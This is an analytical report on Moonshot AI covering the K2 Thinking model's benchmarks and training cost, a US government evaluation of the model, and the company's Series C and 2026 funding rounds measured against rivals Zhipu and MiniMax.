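K2 Thinking is also cheaper to run because it stores most of its weights in 4 bits each. Four bits can represent only 16 values, and rounding a finished model's weights so coarsely usually makes the model worse. Moonshot instead simulated the rounding during the last part of training so the model could adapt to it. The download shrank from about 1 terabyte to 594 gigabytes and the model ran roughly twice as fast, according to *Top Agentic Results, Open Weights*, an article from the online-course company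 DeepLearning.AI.

Moonshot published these scores, in per cent, against the leading American models of the time:

| Test | K2 Thinking | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (text questions, with tools) | 44.9 | 41.7 | 32.0 |
| BrowseComp (finding obscure facts online) | 60.2 | 54.9 | 24.1 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 84.5 | 85.7 | 83.4 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming problems) | 83.1 | 87.0 | 64.0 |
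| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 71.3 | 74.9 | 77.2 |

K2 Thinking led on tests that let it search and use tools, but trailed GPT-5 on science questions and both American models on repairing software, so press reports that it "beat GPT-5" were right about only some tests. The testing firm Artificial Analysis independently supported the claim about tools. Willison reported that K2 Thinking scored 93% on the firm's simulation of telephone-company customer service, the highest result the firm had measured. The model came second in the world and first among open models on the firm's overall index, according to Pandaily's *Kimi K2 Thinking Ranks No. 2 Globally, No. 1 Among Open-Source Models* (2025).

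These rankings date from November 2025, and newer models, including Moonshot's own K3, have since overtaken K2 Thinking. But investors were deciding on the Series C that autumn, and it mattered to them that an open model from a company of a few hundred people had come so close to GPT-5.

### The $4.6 million figure

K2 Thinking's reported training cost attracted as much attention as its scores. On the day of the release, CNBC reported that the model had cost $4.6 million to train, in a story reposted on the blog survival8 (2025). CNBC attributed the figure to one unnamed "source familiar with the matter" and could not verify it. Five days later, in a question-and-answer session on Reddit, Yang said it was "not an official number" but did not offer another. He added that training costs were hard to quantify because much of the money goes on research and experiments (Lv, 2025, *Moonshot AI’s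 CEO Says Reported USD4.6 Million Cost of Training Kimi K2*).

K2's published size allows a rough check. Using the rule of thumb for training computation:

6 × 32 billion active parameters × 15.5 trillion tokens ≈ 3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs

Moonshot trained K2 on Nvidia H800 chips, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China under the export rules. If each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, around 40% of its theoretical maximum, the run would take about 2.1 million chip-hours, or 86 days on a thousand chips. Renting the chips at $2 an hour each would cost $4.1 million.

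So $4.6 million is a believable price for renting the chips for K2's main training run. K2 Thinking is K2 with further training of unknown length, so for that model the source may have meant the cost of the main run, the extra training or both.

Under any of these interpretations, the figure leaves out most of what Moonshot spent on development. Before K2, the company trained Moonlight, ran the trial that revealed the unstable attention scores, and did many smaller experiments on K2's design. Some projects had problems for a long time. Liu Mo describes a method for long inputs that engineers began in May 2023 and shelved because they would have had to rebuild the training software halfway through a large model's training run. The second version worked on small models but kept failing on the large one. The third struggled to summarise long documents until the engineers changed the final layers.

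Salaries and hardware are also missing. Moonshot had just over 300 employees in early 2026. At an assumed average of $100,000 each, their annual pay would be about $30 million. Buying 2,000 chips at an assumed $30,000 each would cost $60 million before servers, networking and electricity, though a company can rent chips instead.

CNBC's story also contrasted the $5.6 million that DeepSeek had reported as V3's training cost with the "billions" OpenAI had spent. DeepSeek's figure likewise covered chip rental at $2 an hour and excluded earlier research, so the story compared the cost of one training run with the spending of a whole company. Moonshot's need to raise $500 million the following month suggests that $4.6 million did not cover the full cost of developing a leading model.

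### The US government's evaluation

In December 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, part of the US Department of Commerce, published its own evaluation of K2 Thinking. CAISI found it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release but still behind the leading American ones. These are its accuracy scores, in per cent; gpt-oss is OpenAI's open-weight model:

| Test | K2 Thinking | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 |
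|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (cybersecurity) | 50.5 | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 40.0 | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 56.2 | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 89.3 | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 |
| MMMLU (knowledge, many languages) | 83.2 | 87.7 | 83.8 | 77.7 | 82.2 |
| GPQA (science) | 83.8 | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 |
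| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 93.1 | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 86.2 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 84.3 | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 77.6 |

CAISI's results conflict most clearly with Moonshot's on SWE-bench Verified, where CAISI's scores are 15 points lower for K2 Thinking and 12 points lower for GPT-5. Results on this test depend heavily on the software that lets a model read files and run commands, so the different set-up probably explains most of the drop. But GPT-5's lead over K2 Thinking also widened, from 3.6 points to 6.8. On graduate-level science the two evaluations almost agree, with K2 Thinking scoring 84.5% in Moonshot's and 83.8% in CAISI's.

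CAISI and Moonshot otherwise ran mostly different tests. CAISI did not test web research or Humanity's Last Exam with tools, where Moonshot claimed its biggest leads, and it compared K2 Thinking with the older Claude Opus 4 instead of Sonnet 4.5. Moonshot published no cybersecurity scores, and K2 Thinking's worst results in CAISI's table were in cybersecurity. On Cybench, it did no better than DeepSeek V3.1 and fell well short of gpt-oss. CAISI's results therefore do not contradict Moonshot's strongest claims, but they show a serious weakness that Moonshot's chosen tests did not reveal.

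CAISI's summary of K2 Thinking is harsher than its test results. It calls the model "only a modest improvement" on DeepSeek V3.1, "in particular" in cybersecurity and mathematics, but the largest gains were in those two fields, with 14 points on CVE-Bench and about 7 on each mathematics test. Gains in software and general knowledge were much smaller.

CAISI also measured political censorship in K2 Thinking by asking it questions in four languages and counting how often the answers matched the Chinese Communist Party's talking points. The rate was about 26% in Chinese, similar to the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested, a version of DeepSeek's R1. It was 7% in English and minimal in Spanish and Arabic. A foreign business using the model in English would seldom notice the censorship, though one serving Chinese speakers might.

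Coverage of the Series C gave a rosier impression. The South China Morning Post article that The Star republished quotes CAISI's phrase about the "growing depth" of China's AI industry, then says the model CAISI had evaluated outperformed GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on several benchmarks. It omits CAISI's conclusion that the model lagged behind American models. A reader could easily mistake Moonshot's scores for the US government's. The article discloses that the newspaper is owned by Alibaba, a large shareholder in Moonshot.

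CAISI's finding on popularity was less bad for Moonshot than it looks. In K2 Thinking's first month, people downloaded it from the model-sharing site Hugging Face only a tenth as often as they had R1 in its first month, and less than a twentieth as often as gpt-oss. Yet it topped the site's popularity ranking a few days after its release, according to The Star's *Why new model of China’s Moonshot AI stirs ‘DeepSeek moment’ debate* (2025). Few people own a machine that can run a 594-gigabyte model, while the smaller version of gpt-oss fits on a good laptop. Those who wanted K2 Thinking but could not run it had to pay someone who could, often Moonshot itself. Yang wrote in his year-end letter to staff that overseas API revenue had grown fourfold between September and November.

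## The Series C round and the founder's letter, October to December 2025

Moonshot seems to have agreed on the valuation for its Series C before it released K2 Thinking. In October 2025, the press reported that the company was raising about $600 million at a pre-money valuation of $3.8 billion. Yang's year-end letter gave the size of the round as $500 million. The reported post-money valuation was $4.3 billion, which also implies a pre-money valuation of $3.8 billion. If the October reports were right, the praise K2 Thinking received in November did not change the valuation.

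### From October's price to December's deal

On 21 November DoNews reported that Moonshot was close to a new round at a valuation of about $4 billion, with an IPO planned for the second half of 2026. Its one-line summary gives $4 billion as the sum raised, which must be a mistake. The same valuation and IPO plan appeared on 9 December in a report that Zhang Yutong had become Moonshot's president, in charge of strategy and commercialisation. Her shares were at the centre of the Recurrent AI dispute. The Series C investors evidently accepted her promotion while the arbitration was still open.

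If the price was fixed in October, that would help explain why investors wanted more shares than they could get, because K2 Thinking made the company more attractive in November and the shares would have cost the same. Moonshot could have asked for a higher price, but it would have risked annoying a lead investor that had already negotiated one. It could also have sold more shares, but it raised $100 million less than the October reports had suggested.

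The $600 million figure may have been a loose estimate, but Moonshot also had good reason to keep the round small. Raising $600 million at the same price would have meant selling 13.6% of the company instead of 11.6%, and Moonshot already had about $900 million in the bank. A founder who expects a much higher price in a few months should sell as little as possible now. Moonshot's valuation reached $20 billion the following May, so the shares it didn't sell in December were worth far more by then.

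Yang's letter and LatePost's report date from Wednesday 31 December 2025. The cryptocurrency news site ChainCatcher published the terms in English that day in *The Dark Side of the Moon completes $500 million Series C financing* (2025), and Caixin Global followed at 1:21 the next morning, Beijing time. Much of the other English coverage is from January 2026, which can make the round look like a 2026 deal. TMTPost's *China's Kimi Completes $500 Mln Funding Round* (2025) dates Yang's announcement to Tuesday, a day too early. None of these outlets reports when the investors signed or paid.

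### What the investors bought

| Part of the company after the round | Value | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Shares that existed before | $3.8 billion | 88.4% |
| IDG Capital's new shares | $150 million | 3.5% |
| Other investors' new shares | $350 million | 8.1% |
| Whole company | $4.3 billion | 100% |

These percentages assume that Moonshot issued new shares for all the money and that $4.3 billion is the post-money figure. ChainCatcher and Pandaily both say the figure is post-money. If it were pre-money, the round would have bought 10.4% of the company, and the price would no longer match October's.

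Moonshot's 15% gain in value since the August 2024 round equals 11% a year. If it was worth $3 billion rather than $3.3 billion after that round, the total gain was 27%. Any shares Moonshot issued to staff between the rounds would reduce the gain per share. In each case, the return was modest for investors in a very risky business.

IDG's investment is the best evidence that the price was fair. Reporters distinguish IDG from the existing shareholders, so it apparently had no earlier stake in Moonshot that would rise in paper value with a high price. It also put in more than a quarter of the money. But nobody has reported whether IDG got special rights in return, which could have made it willing to accept a higher headline valuation.

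Most or all of the other $350 million came from existing shareholders. TechNode names Alibaba, Tencent and Wang Huiwen, a co-founder of the delivery group Meituan, as the existing backers who oversubscribed. Existing shareholders in a private company often have the right to buy enough new shares to keep their percentage, known as their pro rata share. "Oversubscribed" could mean that these backers bought more than that, or that they asked for more and were turned down. The reports do not make clear which happened.

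The difference could be large in Alibaba's case. It owned about 36% of Moonshot in March 2024. If it had bought nothing since, the August 2024 round would have diluted that to about 33%, and the Series C would have cut it to 29%. To stay at 33%, Alibaba would have had to buy 33% of the new shares, for about $165 million, which is more than the lead investor, IDG, paid. Alibaba also took part in the August round, so its pro rata share was probably higher. A lead investor negotiates a round's terms but need not buy the most shares. If Alibaba bought more than its allotment, it was the largest investor in the round, and less than $185 million was left for Tencent, Wang and everyone else.

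Alibaba, named as an investor in the Series C, had made almost half of its 2024 investment in cloud credits. The reports on the Series C do not mention credits. If Alibaba used them again, the round brought in less than $500 million in cash, and Moonshot must have had more than $900 million beforehand.

ChainCatcher reports that Wang has invested a total of $70 million in Moonshot, though his part in the Series C may have been much smaller. At the Series C price, $70 million would buy 1.6% of the company. He presumably paid less per share in earlier rounds, which would make his actual stake larger.

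### Who said what

Moonshot declined to comment on LatePost's report and has not publicly confirmed any of the terms. Yang's letter is the closest substitute for confirmation, but it mentions fewer of the terms than news reports suggest.

| Claim | Where it comes from | Differences between reports |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million raised | Yang's letter | None |
| More than 10 billion yuan in cash | Yang's letter | TMTPost's headline has "$14 Bln Yuan" |
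| $4.3 billion valuation | Unnamed people | TMTPost attributes it to Yang |
| IDG as lead investor | Unnamed people | None |
| Oversubscription | The letter, in Caixin Global; unnamed people, in Pandaily | It is unclear whether this describes the whole round or only the existing shareholders |
| Wang's $70 million | No source given | Only ChainCatcher has it |
| No hurry to go public | Yang's letter | TechNode and The Decoder attribute it to insiders |
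| Growth in users and API revenue | Yang's letter | Reports disagree on the period |

Yang himself made the remark about going public. In the Chinese text, he writes that the company is in no hurry to list in the short term. The financial news site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻) printed the passage seven months later in *超额融资35亿美元，月之暗面逼近500亿估值*, an article from Tencent's finance desk. An insider may well have told LatePost the same thing.

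TMTPost also quotes Yang as writing that the company "has entered a new phase of global expansion". The line is plausible, but the other reports do not include it, and TMTPost got the day wrong and garbled the cash figure in its headline, so it is safer not to rely on the quotation.

Later accounts add little. Sacra, which publishes research on private companies, gives the same sum, valuation and lead investor, but repeating these details a year later does not confirm them. A Hong Kong prospectus would confirm them, because companies listing there must disclose what earlier investors paid. But Moonshot filed for its IPO confidentially, so outsiders could not check the price per share.

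### Ten billion yuan

TechNode converts Yang's cash figure to $1.37 billion and most other outlets convert it to $1.4 billion, a difference due only to exchange rates. TMTPost's headline seems to have mixed up the dollar and yuan figures. If read as 14 billion yuan, it would put Moonshot's cash more than $500 million above what the company claimed, a difference about the size of the whole Series C.

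ChainCatcher compares Moonshot's cash with what two rivals would have after their Hong Kong IPOs. Zhipu had 2.55 billion yuan in June 2025 and expected to raise about 3.8 billion, for a total of 6.35 billion. MiniMax had 7.35 billion in September and expected to raise 3.4 to 3.8 billion, for a total of around 11 billion. ChainCatcher calls Moonshot's cash "comparable" to theirs, which understates its lead over Zhipu. The rivals' totals are also too high, because both companies kept spending for months after those balance-sheet dates. Moonshot had raised about as much privately as its rivals hoped to have after going public, and Yang used this in the letter as an argument for staying private.

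The 10 billion yuan figure is less informative to staff and investors than it seems, because Yang did not compare it with the company's spending. At a hypothetical 200 million yuan a month, the money would last more than four years, but at 1 billion a month it would last only ten months. A company about to expand its computing power could easily move from the lower rate towards the higher one.

### Chips and the next model

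TMTPost lists product development among the uses of the money, along with computing power and Kimi K3. The reports give no planned breakdown of the sum.

At $2 per chip-hour, $500 million would rent 250 million chip-hours, enough to run about 28,500 chips for a year. K2's main training run took roughly 2.1 million chip-hours by the estimate in the previous section, so the Series C could have paid for it more than a hundred times over. Moonshot was clearly raising money for more than a single run of that size, and serving customers would take more chips with every new user. The calculation assumes that the company could get the chips, which US export controls made difficult.

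Reports differ on what K3 was supposed to achieve. TechNode describes the aim as matching "global frontier capabilities by 2026", while an AI-generated digest next to the Caixin Global article describes it as "global leadership in pretraining performance". The second aim is more ambitious, and the digest is a poor source for it.

The aim in the founder's letter is limited to pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions, reason at length and use tools. K2 and K2 Thinking share an architecture but scored very differently on hard questions, which shows how much this later training can add. A company could therefore match its American rivals in pre-training and still sell a weaker product, or make up for a weaker base with better training afterwards. The aim is also hard for outsiders to judge, because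 most published tests measure the finished model.

### Equivalent FLOPs

Some accounts of the letter make the aim of catching up in pre-training more concrete, with a goal of raising K3's "equivalent FLOPs" at least tenfold. TechNode, Pandaily, The Decoder and TMTPost all leave this goal out, so it is less well documented than the cash or the growth figures.

Equivalent FLOPs adjust the ordinary count of operations for how much the model learns from them:

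equivalent FLOPs = actual FLOPs × efficiency gain over an older method

Muon, the optimizer used for K2, is a good example. Moonshot's February 2025 paper, *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, found that Muon could match the usual optimizer, AdamW, with about half the computation, according to TIMEWELL's account of a talk by Yang. At that ratio, a run of 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOPs with Muon is equivalent to about 3 × 10²⁴ with AdamW, without renting more chips.

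A tenfold rise over K2 could not include the gain from Muon, because K2 already used it. K2's main run took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, which would put the target for K3 at 3 × 10²⁵. Moonshot could reach that by doing ten times the arithmetic with the same methods, for about $41 million in chip rental at $2 an hour. Or it could find improvements that made each operation 2.5 times as useful and do four times the arithmetic, for about $16 million. A company with limited access to chips would prefer the second option.

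Yang also values efficiency because the world has only so much good text. In the talk, he argued that getting more out of each token raises "the ceiling of intelligence itself". K2 trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. If a better method learned as much from one token as the old one did from two, training on the same text would be equivalent to training on 31 trillion tokens with the old method. Adding chips without improving the method would only let the company train on the same text again.

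A target in equivalent FLOPs is weak because only the developer can tell whether it has been met. Measuring the efficiency gain requires training models with the old and new methods and comparing them. Companies normally do this with small models, where a failed experiment wastes little compute, but the gain may shrink in a large model. Moonshot could therefore report a tenfold rise in good faith and still be wrong. Users would notice whether K3, released in July 2026, was as good as the American models of its time.

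### The growth figures

Yang also wrote that the number of paying users worldwide was growing by 170% a month. At that rate, 10,000 subscribers would become 27,000 after one month and 1.5 billion after a year, so the figure can only describe a short period of growth from a low starting point.

The growth probably started from a very low base. Moonshot had introduced its current subscriptions in September 2025, alongside an agent feature called "OK Computer", according to The Decoder. A new subscription has few subscribers in its first weeks, so even a small increase can be a large percentage. Yang's letter, as reported, doesn't give the number of paying users or what they pay.

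The outlets also disagree about what the 170% growth in paying users measures. The South China Morning Post article in The Star reports it as month-on-month growth from September to November, which would mean a 7.3-fold increase over the two months. SiliconANGLE reports it as the total rise since the launch of K2 Thinking, which is only a 2.7-fold increase. The monthly version is more likely to be right, because TechNode, Pandaily, TMTPost and The Decoder also report it, and SiliconANGLE was working from the South China Morning Post's article. But these outlets were all reporting on the same letter, so their agreement shows only how most of them read it.

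There is also a smaller doubt about how Moonshot calculated the 170%, if it is an average. Growth of 170% in each of two months multiplies the number of users by 7.3. Growth of 300% in one month and 40% in the next also averages 170%, but multiplies the number of users by 5.6.

The reports also differ on the period the revenue claim covers. The Star reports that overseas API revenue quadrupled between September and November. TechNode says API revenue quadrupled "since November" and does not limit the claim to overseas customers. SiliconANGLE says overseas revenue has risen almost fourfold since K2 Thinking came out, while Pandaily and TMTPost give no period. The Star's version is the most specific, and the letter is more likely to have compared complete months than to have included figures from an unfinished December.

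On that version, it is hard to credit K2 Thinking with all of the growth, as the coverage does. Moonshot released the model on 6 November, so it was on sale for less than four weeks of the period. If revenue doubled in October and again in November, the first doubling came before the release, perhaps because of the September update of K2. If revenue stayed flat in October and quadrupled in November, the new model was probably the cause. Monthly figures would show which of these happened, but Yang does not seem to have given any.

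Caixin Global's digest lists foreign companies that had built K2 models into their products, including the AI search service Perplexity and the cloud platform Vercel. This makes strong overseas demand believable, but it doesn't show that these companies were paying Moonshot, since K2 is an open-weight model.

Neither growth rate shows how much money Moonshot was making. A fourfold rise could take monthly API revenue from $100,000 to $400,000 or from $5 million to $20 million, and only the second would be significant for a company valued at $4.3 billion. The investors had presumably seen the actual amounts, but the staff and the public saw only percentages.

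Revenue figures from the following spring show that this pace did not last. 华尔街见闻 reports that Moonshot's annual recurring revenue was $200 million in April 2026 and $300 million in June, which is growth of about 22% a month. If the number of paying users had kept multiplying by 2.7 each month from November to April, it would have risen more than 140-fold. If revenue had grown at the same rate, it would have been less than $1.5 million a year in November, which seems too low for a company whose investors were preparing to pay $500 million for less than an eighth of it.

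## Rivals go public while Moonshot stays private, January to June 2026

In the letter announcing the Series C, Yang also wrote that Moonshot was in no hurry to list because he judged that it could raise more from private investors than from the stock market. Its Series B and C rounds, he wrote, had each raised more than most IPOs and most private placements by listed companies. Wallstreetcn's *Excess Financing of $3.5 Billion* (2026) prints the passage in English. The following week, two of the other "AI tigers" tested this argument by going public in Hong Kong, Zhipu on 8 January 2026 and MiniMax on 9 January.

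### Two IPOs against one private round

Zhipu raised about HK$4.35 billion ($558 million), according to Linklaters (2026), a law firm that advised it. MiniMax had planned to raise HK$4.19 billion ($538 million) but sold more shares and raised HK$4.8 billion ($619 million), as Yu reports in *MiniMax shares double in Hong Kong debut after US$619m IPO*.

Other reports give different totals for MiniMax. Caixin (2026) gives HK$4.6 billion, probably the amount left after fees, and TechNode (2026) gives HK$5.54 billion. The higher figure is 15% above HK$4.8 billion, and the banks running an IPO can usually buy up to 15% more shares if demand is strong.

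On any of these figures, each IPO raised somewhat more than the $500 million Series C. Yang's comparison holds for these two companies only if it includes the Series B, which raised more than $300 million in August 2024 and brings the total above $800 million. But that compares two rounds, 16 months apart, with a single IPO.

The companies' cash better explains their different choices. Cheng reports in *Moonshot AI sparks investor frenzy as Z.ai and MiniMax reset valuation benchmarks* that the chairman of StepFun, another of the tigers, estimated that staying competitive in base models costs 3 to 5 billion yuan a year. By that estimate, the 2.55 billion yuan that Zhipu held in mid-2025 would have lasted less than a year, MiniMax's 7.35 billion about two years, and Moonshot's 10 billion two to three. Zhipu therefore had a more urgent need than Moonshot for an IPO or a very large private round.

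### What a listing makes public

Zhipu and MiniMax had to disclose their finances to go public. Zhipu had revenue of 191 million yuan and a net loss of 2.36 billion yuan in the first half of 2025, according to Caixin's *China’s Zhipu AI Jumps in Hong Kong Debut* (2026). It spent 1.15 billion yuan on computing, six times its revenue. MiniMax lost $512 million in the first nine months of 2025.

| | Zhipu, first half of 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 |
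|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 191 million yuan (about $27 million) | $53.4 million |
| Net loss | 2.36 billion yuan (about $330 million) | $512 million |
| Loss for every $1 of revenue | about $12 | about $10 |

Companies normally have to pass a profit, revenue or cash flow test to list in Hong Kong. MiniMax said in its listing document that it could not meet those requirements and was applying under Chapter 18C, the rules for "specialist technology" companies.

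The document is far more informative than anything Moonshot had published. It shows that MiniMax's business was quite different from what its language models alone would suggest. Over nine months, more than a third of revenue came from Talkie and its Chinese version, Xingye, apps in which people chat with invented characters, mostly through advertising. Another third came from a video generator. The AI agent app, also called MiniMax, brought in only $756,000, or 1.4% of revenue.

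MiniMax also defines a paying customer of its developer platform, as someone who used at least $50 worth of API calls in the period. There were about 2,500 of them, against 700 in 2024. Dividing the platform's revenue by those numbers gives about $12,500 per customer in 2024 and, at an annual rate, about $8,200 in 2025. MiniMax acknowledges that average spending fell and presents this as good news, because smaller customers were joining. Outsiders have the figures they need to dispute that reading. Yang's letter gave a growth rate for paying users but no count or definition of them.

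Zhipu and MiniMax continued to disclose their results after listing. Zhipu's 2025 revenue rose 132% to 724 million yuan, but its net loss was 4.7 billion yuan, more than the 3.76 billion analysts had expected, China Daily (2026) reported on 1 April. MiniMax's revenue was $79.0 million, above a forecast of $71.4 million, according to Wallstreetcn (2026). Moonshot, as a private company, did not have to publish its results and could choose which numbers to give investors, and when.

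### How the shares performed

Zhipu's shares slipped just below their offer price of HK$116.20 during the first morning of trading, which TMTPost's *Zhipu AI Shares Fall Below IPO Price in Hong Kong Debut* (2026) took as a sign of caution about Chinese AI. They finished the day up 13%, giving the company a market value of HK$57.9 billion ($7.4 billion). MiniMax had a stronger debut. According to RTHK's *MiniMax share price doubles on Hong Kong debut* (2026), small investors applied for more than 1,830 times the shares available to them, and the price rose from HK$165 to HK$345 in a day.

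Shares in Zhipu and MiniMax reached new highs on 12 February, when each company released a new model. By 17 February Zhipu was worth more than HK$220 billion and MiniMax more than HK$260 billion. By 6 May Zhipu had risen to HK$414 billion, while MiniMax had slipped to HK$251.7 billion. In June Zhipu's market value reached $119 billion, 18 times its value at the offer price, according to Caproasia's *China $119 Billion Hong Kong-Listed Artificial Intelligence Startup Zhipu AI* (2026).

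These market values may be a poor guide to what all of a company's shares would fetch. Zhipu sold 37.4 million shares in its IPO, about 8.5% of the company. When so few shares are available and many people want them, a modest amount of buying can add billions to the company's market value.

### From $4.3 billion to $20 billion

On 21 January, within three weeks of the Series C announcement, GMT Eight's *Alibaba-Backed Moonshot AI Sees Valuation Jump After Hong Kong IPO Boom* (2026) reported that Moonshot was closing a round at a higher valuation of about $4.8 billion. No later account of the company's funding lists a deal at that valuation. The figure equals the Series C valuation plus $500 million, so it might describe a second sale of that size on the same terms, or it might be the Series C itself with the new money counted twice.

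Bloomberg's *China AI startup Moonshot targets US$10 bil valuation* reports that talks on the next round began in late January and that Alibaba, Tencent and the venture firm 5Y Capital had committed more than $700 million by 17 February, though Moonshot might still miss its $10 billion target. The same day, CnTechPost's *Moonshot nears completion of new funding round, valuation surpasses $10 billion* (2026) cited a Chinese newspaper that treated the valuation as settled and said the round after it had already begun. By 14 March, Bloomberg also treated the $700 million at $10 billion as secured, and reported talks to raise up to $1 billion more at a valuation of about $18 billion (*Chinese AI start-up Moonshot seeking funds at US$18 bil valuation*).

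In May, Moonshot raised its largest sum yet. *Kimi maker Moonshot to raise $2 billion at $20 billion valuation* (CnTechPost, 2026), citing a LatePost story of 6 May, reports that Meituan's venture arm led the round with more than $200 million, and that the state-owned phone company China Mobile and the private equity firm CPE took part. A day later HF Capital, which had advised some of the investors, announced the deal, and the Meituan fund confirmed its investment to Bloomberg. This round is the best confirmed of Moonshot's 2026 deals up to June, though HF Capital later removed the details from its WeChat post (Jiang, 2026, *Moonshot AI eyes US$30 billion valuation as China’s AI race intensifies*).

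Jiang dates the completion of the round to May. But on 8 June Bloomberg's *China’s Moonshot AI Seeks $30 Billion Value in New Funding Talks* (2026) said it was still "on the verge of closing", and at the end of the month the STAR Market Daily, a Chinese financial newspaper, reported that it had recently closed. Most likely, the investors agreed terms in May, then paid for and received their shares in June.

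| Month | Sum | Valuation | Status at the end of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | $500 million | $4.3 billion, post-money | Closed |
| January | not known | about $4.8 billion | Near closing in one report, then no further trace |
| February | more than $700 million | $10 billion | Secured by March |
| March | up to $1 billion | about $18 billion | Talks, which probably led to the May deal |
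| May | about $2 billion | $20 billion, post-money | Closed, probably in June |
| June | $1 billion to $2 billion | $30 billion to $31.5 billion, pre-money | Talks |

BlockBeats' *Kimi completes over $3.5 billion in financing, valuation rises to $35 billion* (2026) lists $18 billion as a valuation that Moonshot reached early in the year. Bloomberg reported in June that the Meituan round valued the company at $20 billion after the investment. Subtracting the $2 billion raised leaves a pre-money valuation of $18 billion, so the talks in March and the deal in May were probably the same round, which grew from $1 billion to $2 billion. Bloomberg's count supports this, because it called the new talks in June Moonshot's third financing in six months, and a separate deal at $18 billion would make them the fourth.

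LatePost reported that Moonshot closed three rounds worth a total of $1.9 billion in January and February, about $700 million more than the $1.2 billion from the Series C and the February deal. The difference may come from another share sale that no other outlet described, or some of the money that LatePost counted in February may also have been included in the May total.

Dates and valuations are a safer way to identify the rounds than the series letters reporters use. Wallstreetcn and BlockBeats both call the May round Series D, but BlockBeats calls the next round, in July, Series F and lists no Series E. The sequence would work if the February deal was Series D and the May deal was Series E.

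The headline valuation rose to 4.7 times its December level by May, but the share price rose less. If the $10 billion valuation in February included the new money, the price per share rose by a factor of 2.2 from December to February and 1.8 from February to May, or 3.9 overall.

### Which was the better source of money?

Between December and May, Moonshot raised at least $3.2 billion privately, several times what either IPO brought in. Judging only by the money raised as of spring 2026, Yang was right to keep the company private.

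DeepSeek's first outside funding round, in June, also supported Yang's view. It raised $7.4 billion at a valuation of more than $50 billion, on terms that would be very hard to get on a stock exchange. Commercial investors agreed to have no voting rights and not to sell for five years, according to Gordon (2026), in *Moonshot, DeepSeek, and the Great Chinese AI IPO Rush*. Almost $3 billion came from DeepSeek's founder, so the round is weaker evidence of outside investors' generosity than its size suggests.

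A listed company can raise money on the stock market more than once. In July, Zhipu sold new shares for HK$31.41 billion, or about $4 billion, Baker McKenzie (2026) reports. This was seven times what it raised in its IPO and twice Moonshot's May round. MiniMax also raised HK$16.04 billion (about $2 billion) after its IPO by selling new shares and convertible bonds, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares (Davis Polk's *MiniMax concurrent HK$16.04 billion placement of shares and convertible bonds*). It was also exploring a second listing in Shanghai. Zhipu planned to raise 15 billion yuan, or $2.2 billion, through its own listing there, according to Caixin (2026).

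Zhipu's share sales also diluted existing owners much less than Moonshot's did. Moonshot's three deals from December to May sold 11.6%, 7% and 10% of the company, so someone who owned 10% before the Series C and bought nothing more would have had about 7.4% after all three. Zhipu's IPO sold about 8.5%. At its June market value of $80 billion to $119 billion, the $4 billion sale would have sold another 3% to 5%. A 10% holding in Zhipu would have shrunk to about 8.8%, and the company would have raised $4.6 billion, compared with Moonshot's $3.2 billion.

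Yang could not have known in December that Zhipu's shares would rise 18-fold, and his decision would have looked wise if they had fallen. Moonshot had less revenue than Zhipu, so it might not have got the same price in an IPO. Listing in Hong Kong also requires approval from China's securities regulator, which Gordon notes can be difficult for companies in strategic technologies to get. But the letter compared only how much money each market would supply. It did not mention what share of the company investors would want in return, and the stock market was a much better deal on that measure in 2026.

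By 26 March Moonshot was reportedly considering a Hong Kong listing (Longport's *Moonshot AI Reportedly Considering Hong Kong Listing with Valuation at $18 Billion*), less than three months after Yang had told staff there was no hurry. In late July Gordon cited media reports that it was preparing to list there within six months. Part of the reason may have been to keep staff, because stock options, the right to buy shares at a fixed price, are worth more to employees who can sell the shares on an exchange. LatePost reported in May that competitors were trying to hire Moonshot's core employees and that the company planned to give out many more options.

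### Developers replace chatbot users

Moonshot's revenue was tiny when the year began. In March, one of Bloomberg's sources said that the company's sales in a single month had exceeded its revenue for all of 2025. Its ARR passed $100 million at about that time, or roughly $8 million a month. If the monthly sales were close to that, Moonshot earned less than $10 million in 2025, compared with MiniMax's $79 million. The comparison is rough because prepaid annual subscriptions can inflate one month's sales. But Bloomberg also described Moonshot as trailing both rivals in turning its technology into a business.

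Early in the year, two things changed this. The first was Kimi K2.5, a new model that Moonshot released in January. By mid-February it was one of the most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, and Artificial Analysis ranked it second among open models, behind Zhipu's GLM-5. The second was the sudden popularity of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people could run with a model of their choice. Moonshot was among the first to offer a hosted version, Kimi Claw, so that paying users didn't have to set it up themselves.

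Someone who asks a chatbot a question might use a few thousand tokens, while an agent that reads files, calls tools and checks its own work can use hundreds of times as many on one task. For a company that charges by the token, a small number of developers using agents can be worth more than the large audience of free users that Moonshot spent so much on advertising to win in 2024.

Programming was the most valuable use. Wallstreetcn reports that in March the company behind Cursor, a popular AI code editor, admitted it had built its own product on a Kimi model. The American company had plenty of other models to choose from. It is unclear what Moonshot earned from this, since Kimi's weights are open.

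Kimi K2.6 followed in April. Like K2 from the previous July, it has about 1 trillion parameters and 384 experts, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open-source AI developer Moonshot AI raises $2B at $20B+ valuation* (2026). It improved mainly in coding, and it could divide a job among up to 300 copies of itself. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI targets a $30 billion valuation* reports that it matched the then-recent American models GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on coding tests.

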